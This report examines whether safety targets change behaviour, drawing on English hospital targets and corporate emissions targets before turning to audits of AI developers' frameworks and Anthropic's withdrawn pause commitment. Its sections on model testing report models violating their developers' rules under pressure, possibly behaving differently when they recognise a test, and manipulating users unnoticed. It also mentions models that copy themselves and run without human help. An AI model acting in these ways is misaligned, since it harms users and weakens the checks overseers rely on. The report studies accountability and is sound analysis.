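Some English organisations made their results look better by bunching them just inside the limit. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. A chart of response times in such a service spikes at eight minutes, where accurate records would show a gradual decline. Waiting times in emergency departments also peaked at their four-hour limit, though less sharply.

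Propper and colleagues found no such bunching in waits for hospital admission. A likely reason is that the maximum wait fell every year, so a patient just inside this year's limit would soon exceed the next one. The eight-minute and four-hour limits, by contrast, stayed the same.

Other organisations changed what they counted. Bevan and Hood report that the share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% at some ambulance services to over 50% at others. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours of entering. To meet a target for finding patients a bed, managers put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments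 were made by junior staff following a mistaken procedure, while others looked deliberate.

Propper and colleagues compared this kind of relabelling with real work. They measured the pressure on each hospital as the share of its waiting list that would breach the target within three months unless treated. For an average hospital, one extra percentage point of pressure led to about 40 more admissions, 14 more removals from the list and 8 more suspensions per quarter. A suspension temporarily stopped a patient's wait from counting. Some of the removed or suspended patients may have recovered or been unavailable, so the figures don't show how much of this was gaming, but they suggest that hospitals responded mainly by treating more people.

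Hospitals also moved effort away from work that no target covered. Doctors reported that managers had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

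Nobody knows how common gaming was, because there was no systematic audit and much of the data came from the organisations being assessed. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations appeared to do it. According to official figures for 2004–05, hospitals saw 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they were seen within that time. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

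### Whether other care suffered

Propper and colleagues found no sign in death rates that hospitals had met their targets by neglecting other patients. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points in England relative to Scotland, a large change when the average was 1.7%. For emergency heart attack patients, the fall was 2.1 points from an average of 15.8%. English hospitals under more pressure from the targets had no higher death rates than others.

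These findings are compatible with the harm at the eye hospital. National death rates don't show that 25 people went blind, and the figures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, which may exclude people whom managers removed from the list. Good results on the targets also didn't guarantee good care in other areas. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

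Propper and colleagues suggest why the harm wasn't greater. Most people agreed that waits were too long, so staff may have treated the targets as a shared mission. Hospitals also knew the timetable years ahead and had extra money, which made it easier to reorganise than to rely on short-term fixes. Staff at AI developers may similarly be less likely to game a safety target they believe in, especially if they have the time and budget to meet it.

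### Emissions targets that disappeared

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined what happened to 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020. It used reports the companies submitted to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from businesses. It counted a target as disappeared if the company hadn't met it and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due, but still reported to CDP on other matters.

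| Outcome | Companies | Press releases about the outcome | Companies with news coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) gives the airline Finnair as one example. In 2020, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention the climate target due that year. The airline had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

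Jiang and colleagues found that 63% of the companies whose results they could calculate would have missed the targets that disappeared. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 200 would have missed them, more than twice the 88 recorded misses. The pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020. A disappearance may still be a sign of progress if the company replaced the old target with a more ambitious one.

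Companies that did report a miss to CDP rarely drew attention to it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports from 78 of them. Only 26 acknowledged the miss, and 16 of those used a plain word such as "failed" or "missed".

Announcing a target had improved companies' ratings and media coverage, but the researchers found few consequences for missing one. Compared with companies that had met their targets, those that missed them saw no significant change in share price, tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals on the environment. One rating agency did give lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

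The only three misses that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted them. After articles with headlines about the failure, FedEx's shares fell about 4% and Kraft Heinz's about 6% relative to what the wider market would predict. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest companies may suffer more for admitting a miss than for keeping quiet.

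### Do targets lead to cuts, or do companies that plan cuts set targets?

The fact that 61% of the companies met their targets does not show that the targets worked. A company that already plans to close its coal plants can safely announce a target, and its emissions will fall with or without the announcement. Researchers call this a *selection problem*, because the companies that set targets differ from the rest in ways that also affect the result.

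Suppose 50 companies already plan to cut emissions by 20% and another 50 plan no cuts. Forty companies in the first group and ten in the second announce targets, but the targets don't change how much any company cuts. The companies with targets will cut emissions by an average of 16%, and those without by 4%. Someone who compared the two groups would wrongly credit the targets with a cut of 12 percentage points.

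Selection can also hide a real effect. If heavy polluters announce targets because they are under public pressure, their poor results may make useful targets look ineffective. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with 2020 targets had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP, while companies that first set targets in later years tended to have worse records than those that set them earlier. They suggest that the later companies may have seen that missing a target had few consequences.

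In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used generative AI to find 2,417 announcements and measured how share prices reacted. Prices tended to fall, especially when the company's plans were more credible, and the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more. Their earlier study found no significant reaction, but that test covered only 90 companies.

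Investors may have recognised which companies were about to spend money on real cuts. If so, the announcements were informative, and the market response helps distinguish serious targets from empty ones. But the study compares companies that announced targets with one another, so it can't show what they would have done without a target.

The hospital study largely avoids this problem because the government imposed the targets on every hospital in England, including those that expected to miss them. Safety frameworks are more like corporate emissions targets, because developers originally chose whether to publish them and still write most of the terms. A developer that expects to be careful has less to lose by publishing, and any developer can write a threshold it expects to meet. If developers with frameworks have fewer accidents, that alone won't show that the frameworks prevented accidents.

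### Why the two sectors failed differently

The stop-rule condition described earlier helps explain the contrast, because it depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the resulting loss. Hospital managers faced monthly monitoring and could lose their careers. Companies that missed their emissions targets rarely drew attention and, on average, suffered no measurable loss.

But strong penalties also give managers more reason to falsify results. Hospitals supplied much of their own data and nobody audited it systematically, so some altered records when that was easier than treating patients. Penalties therefore need independent checks on the data.

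A target's effect also depends on whether the organisation can withdraw it. Unlike English hospitals, companies could withdraw their targets. In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, 34% of companies' targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it, or that companies elsewhere may have reported success less accurately. If the first explanation is right, public pressure on AI developers could lead them to delete or weaken their commitments unless someone tracks the changes.

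Beating a target can also lead to a harder one. Soviet planners often based next year's target on this year's output, so factory managers had reason to stop just above the plan. Bevan and Hood quote a saying that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". An AI developer may similarly hide that it could easily meet a stricter standard if it expects outsiders to demand that standard next.

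### What carries over to AI

Hospital waits are measured in days and emissions in tonnes, and people broadly agree on what both mean. AI developers have no comparable measure of catastrophic risk. Even deaths in surgery, which are far more common than AI catastrophes, are a poor measure of one surgeon's skill. If a surgeon performs 100 operations a year and each patient has a 2% chance of dying, the surgeon will average two deaths a year but have three or more in about one year out of three, even if the risk never changes. Bevan and Hood also mention anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who may have the most to gain.

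The record is even less informative for rarer events. A developer whose work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the annual risk is ten times lower, that chance is 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone distinguish between these two levels of risk.

Developers therefore have to set targets for things they can observe, such as test results, security measures and records of how their models behave. Bevan and Hood distinguish dials, which give a reliable reading, from "tin openers", which only show where to investigate further. Most AI safety tests are closer to tin openers, so a developer that treats a passing result as a reliable reading may miss a danger.

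AI developers could game targets in the same ways hospitals did. An ambulance service could affect its results by deciding which calls were life-threatening, and a developer can do the same by deciding whether its model has reached a capability threshold. A company could also move its safety staff onto the tests required before a release and neglect models it uses only internally, much as the eye hospital neglected follow-up appointments. The hospital evidence doesn't show that AI developers do these things, but it suggests what an auditor should check.

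Bevan and Hood recommend making gaming harder by auditing the data, making some random visits and keeping parts of the assessment unpredictable. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. For AI, an outside body could publish the standard a model must meet but keep the exact questions and inspection dates secret until afterwards. This would make it harder for the developer to train a model to pass the test, and the public could still examine the method later.

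Jiang and colleagues recommend that companies announce results on fixed dates, as they already do for earnings, and that monitors also track targets that have disappeared. This should be easier in AI, where a few developers receive a lot of attention, than among a thousand companies with emissions targets. The approach would suit a dated goal such as Anthropic's plan for central records by 1 January 2027, because anyone can ask on that day whether the company has met it. A pause commitment has no such date. To judge whether a developer kept it, outsiders first have to establish that the condition for pausing has arisen, and the evidence for that may be inside the company.

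## What audits of AI developers' commitments found

Outsiders can rarely see how an AI company makes its decisions, but they can compare its published commitments with later versions, with what it discloses about its conduct, and with how its models behave. Researchers made all three comparisons in 2025 and 2026 and found that developers often changed commitments without listing the changes, that some companies disclosed very little about how they were keeping their commitments, and that models often broke their developers' rules in tests.

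### What changelogs leave out

Few people reread a whole safety framework each time it changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much a reader would miss by relying instead on the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

Zhu collected the published frameworks of twelve developers and their accounts of each revision. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including new ones. Zhu counted a change as *material* if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who is involved, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what must happen as a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but renumbering a paragraph didn't.

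For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the developer's account would know about it. Three real changes illustrate the possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's changelog states that its measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partially announced.** Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but doesn't give the direction.
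- **Silent.** OpenAI dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access", leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

Developers had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 64% were silent under the strict standard, which counts partially announced changes as silent, and 30% were silent under the lenient standard, which does not.

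| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

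xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. In one, it removed a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a particular test and substituted general criteria for acceptable risk. Developers also sometimes replaced a file without changing its version number. Meta did this in March 2025, when it deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its framework. The framework then covered only models that exceed the most capable existing ones.

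When a developer revises a commitment without announcing it, a broken promise is harder to notice. People who know only the old text will still expect what it promised, and an auditor who checks the developer's conduct against only the new text will see no breach.

### How a threshold lost its number

Google DeepMind's framework has a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0, from February 2025, set this threshold at a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 followed that September, and the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". In this version, a model reaches the threshold if it "has been used" to accelerate development and progress is accelerating "from historical rates".

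If a new model helped AI progress run at 2.2 times its average pace for 2020–2024, an outsider could make a strong case under the old text that the model had crossed the threshold. Under the new text, the company could choose a different historical period for comparison or argue that the increase wasn't substantial. The removal of "can" may matter even more, because the threshold now applies only after the acceleration has happened, whereas the old wording also covered a model that could accelerate research but hadn't yet been used for it.

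Zhu codes this change as partially announced, because the announcement pointed to the definitions but didn't mention that this one had become vaguer. The change therefore counts as silent only under the strict standard. Zhu's rules generally treat the removal of an example as immaterial, which could apply to "2x", but the dated baseline and the word "can" were part of the rule itself. Google DeepMind may have had a good reason to drop a figure that is hard to measure, and could have given that reason in its announcement.

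### Why a redline is different

A changelog is a summary, so its author decides what to include. A *redline* is a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the largest, the 2026 rewrite that dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

Zhu compared a redline with the changelog and version history for one of Anthropic's smaller revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes. The redline marked all five. Someone who read only the changelog and version history would have missed two under the strict standard and one under the lenient one. Readers of a redline still have to pick out the material changes, because it marks a corrected date the same way as a weakened promise. Six of the fifteen passages marked in this revision were purely editorial.

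A long account of a revision can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of the 2026 rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard. Developers who listed more separate items tended to omit less, but the evidence is weak because it covers only eight revisions, and the pattern almost disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes. Zhu recommends that developers list every material change and its direction, which goes further than California's and the European Union's requirements to justify revisions.

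### Whether commitments are getting weaker

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings, but leaving those out lowers the figure only to 70%. The 75% figure doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker, partly because it excludes 173 new commitments. If each of these counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all changes. Both percentages also give every change equal weight, so a new promise to publish a summary counts as much as a lost promise to stop training.

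Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings under the strict standard (70% against 52%). Under the lenient standard, the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore mentioned the general area of a commitment about as often when they weakened it as when they strengthened it, but they were less clear about how it had changed when they weakened it.

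Much of the gap comes from Google DeepMind. In its two revisions, all 23 weakenings were silent under the strict standard, compared with 6 of 17 strengthenings. In Zhu's counts for the other companies, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were silent. Zhu notes that the gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, but four of the eight contained no more than four strengthenings each.

The coding is another reason for caution. One of Anthropic's Claude models coded the changes first, and Zhu then reviewed the difficult cases. Claude models were run again to check the results, but no other person coded the changes independently. Checking the disputed cases lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. In a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on what had changed, but their agreement on whether the developer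 had announced the change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Models from the same family may also make the same errors, and some of the documents these models coded came from Anthropic.

These problems matter less for the main finding. The two additional models put the strict rate for the sample at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that changelogs fail to identify about half of material changes or more. It is much less certain that developers are especially likely to leave out changes that reflect badly on them.

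Zhu draws no conclusions about motives. Changelog writers may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual edits. That would explain why many edits go unmentioned, but not why weakenings would go unmentioned more often. Companies may also be more eager to describe what they have added. Nobody has measured this in other industries' safety documents, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusual.

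### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

A framework that never changed might still require very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) classifies the framework's clauses by how strongly they push people towards an action. A clause may demand or refuse an action, leaving no way around it, or may only request, encourage, discourage or allow it.

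The audit concluded that the April 2025 framework requests tests for three kinds of risk (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) but requires no tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board can reverse these decisions.

The finding that the framework demands nothing is partly a result of the method. Coggins and colleagues reason that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary document could demand anything. Zhu's study instead counts "must" and "will" as the strongest level of commitment. Both approaches are reasonable, because Zhu asked how firmly a company had worded its commitments, while Coggins and colleagues asked whether anything would stop it from breaking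 them.

Some of their other criticisms are less convincing. They object that the framework prioritizes only three of 24 categories in a database of AI risks, but the 24 include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on severe risks isn't meant to cover. They also argue that by removing the "Medium" level of dangerous capabilities from the framework, OpenAI encourages the release of models at that level. OpenAI said it removed the level because the level had played no part in its decisions. The removal may show that OpenAI tolerates such models, but not that it encourages their release.

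Coggins and colleagues' analysis of who makes the decisions is more useful. The framework lets the chief executive waive its rules, so enforcement depends on the board. They doubt the board's independence because the chief executive helped to lead its safety committee, but their evidence is a 2024 announcement that may have been out of date by the time the framework appeared.

The framework's escape clause is also stricter than their summary suggests. If a rival releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards only if it publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim. An outsider could check at least whether OpenAI had acknowledged the change.

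### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

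The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. A company earned a point if its own publications gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. A zero on an indicator therefore doesn't prove that the company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reason to say little about how it protects its model weights.

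Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17% in their summary and 23% in their results, because they list Palantir, a data analysis company, at 0% in one place and 100% in another. Either way, most companies had disclosed nothing that earned a point.

High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither received the points automatically. Among the eight companies whose models produce sound or images, the average was 84%. Every company also earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all belonged to the same government consortium.

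Some promises were too vague to score with confidence. For example, signatories had committed to "protecting children" without specifying how. Meta earned the point for this commitment by working with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, compared with about half if they had guessed at random.

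The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. Two extra months of preparation can hardly explain such a large gap, since both groups had over 15 months before the scoring ended.

The individual scores support this explanation. Six of the first seven signatories were large developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37%, although it signed on the same day. The early signatories' scores may therefore reflect the kind of company that signs early more than the effect of signing.

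The study can't show that the pledge changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before the pledge and none for similar companies that didn't sign. Its automated search covered actions "since the beginning of 2023", so a company could receive credit for something it did months before signing. The same selection problem arises with corporate emissions targets.

### What a safety grade measures

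Safety indices cover more topics and rely more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. They used 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its preparations for extreme risks from future AI.

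The index doesn't measure how well companies keep their own promises. Some indicators concern test results or safety research, while others record whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now or returned the institute's questionnaire. A developer could meet every target it had published and still get a poor grade because its targets were weak or its lobbying conflicted with them. The index is therefore more useful for judging a company's general approach to safety than for deciding whether to believe a particular commitment.

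The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators within each area. Since the previous edition, the institute has added two indicators and a new panel member. A small drop in grade, such as OpenAI's from C+ to C, may therefore reflect a change in the grading as much as a change in the company.

A developer's grade can also rise while one of its important promises gets weaker. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework. This matches Zhu's finding that Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, more than any other. But the same revision replaced Meta's rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release once safeguards have reduced the risk. Good safeguards may make an otherwise dangerous model acceptable to release, so the new rule isn't necessarily reckless, but the public now depends on Meta's judgement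 of its safeguards.

The institute's reviewers noticed a similar problem across the industry. They criticised even the four top-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause.

### Testing models against their own rules

A target for how a model should behave is easier to check from outside, because anyone with access to the model can test it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models from six companies against 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, the sixteen models responded, and other models judged whether each response complied with the statement.

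The main measure was deliberately undemanding. It tested whether a developer's model followed that developer's document, with the developer's own model as the judge. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

These scores are a poor basis for ranking the companies because each company's models were tested against a different document, and some rules are harder to follow than others. Google's Gemini models were tested against 2022 rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. The scores also don't measure how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use, because the researchers wanted both good and bad responses and so selected prompts that GPT-4.1 had handled with varying success.

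Some of the failures came from how the commitments were drafted. Under OpenAI's specification, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but it should also give only generic advice and acknowledge its lack of expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant, although CPR might have saved the person's life. Training a model to do well on this test could make it less helpful in an emergency, just as pursuing hospital targets could make care worse.

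The models in that study are now old, and later work uses harder tests. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then pressures models to break them over several turns of conversation. *BMMS* (2026) compares how often models from different developers violate the same document's hard constraints, the rules meant to hold whatever a user says.

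| Model | Violations of hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 41.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 31.7% |
| Two other models that OpenAI didn't make | 22.0% and 23.2% |
| Two of Anthropic's Claude models | 19.5% and 19.1% |

The result for GPT-4o is partly unfair, because OpenAI published the version of the Model Spec used in the test sixteen months after it released the model. GPT-5.5, which is newer than that version, did better but still broke OpenAI's rules more often than other companies' models did. This comparison is more informative than comparing two companies' scores on their own documents, because every model was tested on the same rules under the same pressure.

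This result also weakens a simple argument for publishing specifications. If models follow OpenAI's rules better when OpenAI didn't build them, good behaviour in these tests probably depends more on how each company trains its models in general than on who wrote the specification. A specification may still help its developer improve. The gap between the two OpenAI models is consistent with that, but newer models may have improved for other reasons.

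OpenAI presents its Model Spec as a goal rather than a guarantee. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes it as a "north star" that the company is continually bringing its systems closer to. On that reading, the violations show how far OpenAI's models still fall short of the goal. OpenAI has also published its own tests of how well its models follow the document, which makes the shortfall easier to see.

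Even good tests have limits. Anthropic cautions that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and that a deliberate search for failures gives only a rough idea of how common they are. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that some failures are also hard to spot. For example, a user may not realise that a model has manipulated them.

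### What public documents can't show

GovAI distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about the processes developers follow. Outsiders have much less evidence about processes. They can read that OpenAI's advisory group reviews a model before release, but usually not what the group recommended, whether the chief executive overruled it, or how long it had to review the model. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

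A score could be too low if a company with excellent security discloses little about it, or too high if a company with a well-written framework ignores it under pressure. To tell these companies apart, an auditor would need internal records, such as the dates of safety tests, the results that staff saw before a release, and the exceptions that managers approved. Cases in which following the framework was expensive would be the most useful.

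No audit of public documents can show what a developer would have done if it had published nothing. Companies with published frameworks score higher in the *AI Safety Index*, partly because one of its six areas assesses the frameworks themselves. The companies that publish the most also tend to be large developers with big safety teams, which may explain some of the difference.

A better study would choose practices whose adoption outsiders can date, such as independent testing before release or rewards for reporting flaws. Researchers could track adoption at each company before and after it published a commitment, and compare this with adoption at similar companies that had not yet published one. Some of this could already be done with archived web pages. The comparison would still be difficult, because most leading developers published their frameworks within about eighteen months of one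 another, while governments were pressing all of them to act.

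## What happened to promises to pause AI development

Anthropic made its pause commitment in September 2023, widened the exceptions in 2024 and withdrew it in February 2026. Until then, it had apparently never had to stop work to keep the commitment. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work anyway, mostly because of accidents and worrying test results.

### The promise in its first form

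Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 would apply to a model that made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't follow the safety procedures for those models' ASL.

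The policy also described how a pause would begin and end. Anthropic would test a model each time its *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. Anthropic set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin, so that a model was unlikely to reach the danger point between tests. If a test triggered before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write new tests and resume training once its board approved the change. If the model was close to the danger point, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that point, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

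Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and predicted that the main ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

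But the 2023 text also said that the policy "can and likely will be amended", and the board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Readers could therefore interpret the text either as a binding commitment to pause or as a plan that Anthropic was free to rewrite.

### How the exceptions widened

At first, Anthropic allowed itself one exception, for an "extreme emergency". It might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent that catastrophe. Anthropic would consult governments first and publish its reasons as far as possible. Ordinary competition didn't qualify, and in a footnote the company refused to lower a model's safety level just because rivals' models were equally dangerous, since that could lead to a "race to the bottom".

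Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, allowed something close to what that footnote had ruled out. If another developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

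Anthropic put this escape clause in a footnote too, and none of the eleven entries in the changelog for version 2.0 mentions it. In that changelog, the company introduced the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. People who read only that summary would still have believed that the promise was almost unconditional.

Version 2.0 also added steps before a pause. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking some of a model's answers. If such measures weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. While a model's security wasn't good enough, Anthropic would also pause the training of any new model that was at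 least as capable. Temporary measures can protect people as well as a pause would, but the two people who approved them would also judge whether they did.

### The dispute over ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had not kept this promise, and that the main version history on its website didn't mention that the promise had been removed. A redline linked from the same page did discuss the change.

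An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete pointed out that the original promise had also covered tests that would warn Anthropic when a model was approaching those abilities.

Anthropic had dropped this promise in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at the end of March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4. The changelog in version 3.4 explains that dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into discrete levels. The company would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic therefore didn't break the policy in force when it released Opus 4 without ASL-4 tests, but only because it had removed the requirement.

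Anthropic made a second change in May, when version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees would be capable of such a theft, and that those few didn't significantly affect the risk. This argument may be correct, and so may the reasoning about ASL-4. But when a company relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because it learned something or to avoid the burden of complying.

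The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Trust. This process limits executives only if the board is willing to refuse them. Neither the public nor the customers and employees who might have relied on the old text had a veto.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justified the change mainly by arguing that if one company paused alone, less careful companies could set the pace of AI development. Anthropic added that a company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

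When Anthropic announced the new version, it described three difficulties with the old one. The first was uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even a long laboratory trial on biological risks gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The second difficulty was that the US government had become more interested in economic growth and competition than in AI safety. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a US research institute, has described a security standard for stopping the most capable hackers, and considers it "currently not possible" to meet. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

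All three difficulties concern future safeguards. Anthropic says it could meet the ASL-3 standard, which led to the filters mentioned earlier, alone and at a reasonable cost. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, emphasised how much work meeting the standard had taken, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's blog.

Anthropic's promise to pause seems to have made it build some safeguards sooner, although the evidence comes from the company itself. The ASL-3 safeguards were demanding but achievable, so they didn't test whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the required safeguards in time.

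Anthropic didn't remove every promise to delay. Under version 3.4, it will still hold back development and release in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
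- **All its competitors are careful.** If every company that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match or exceed their protection.

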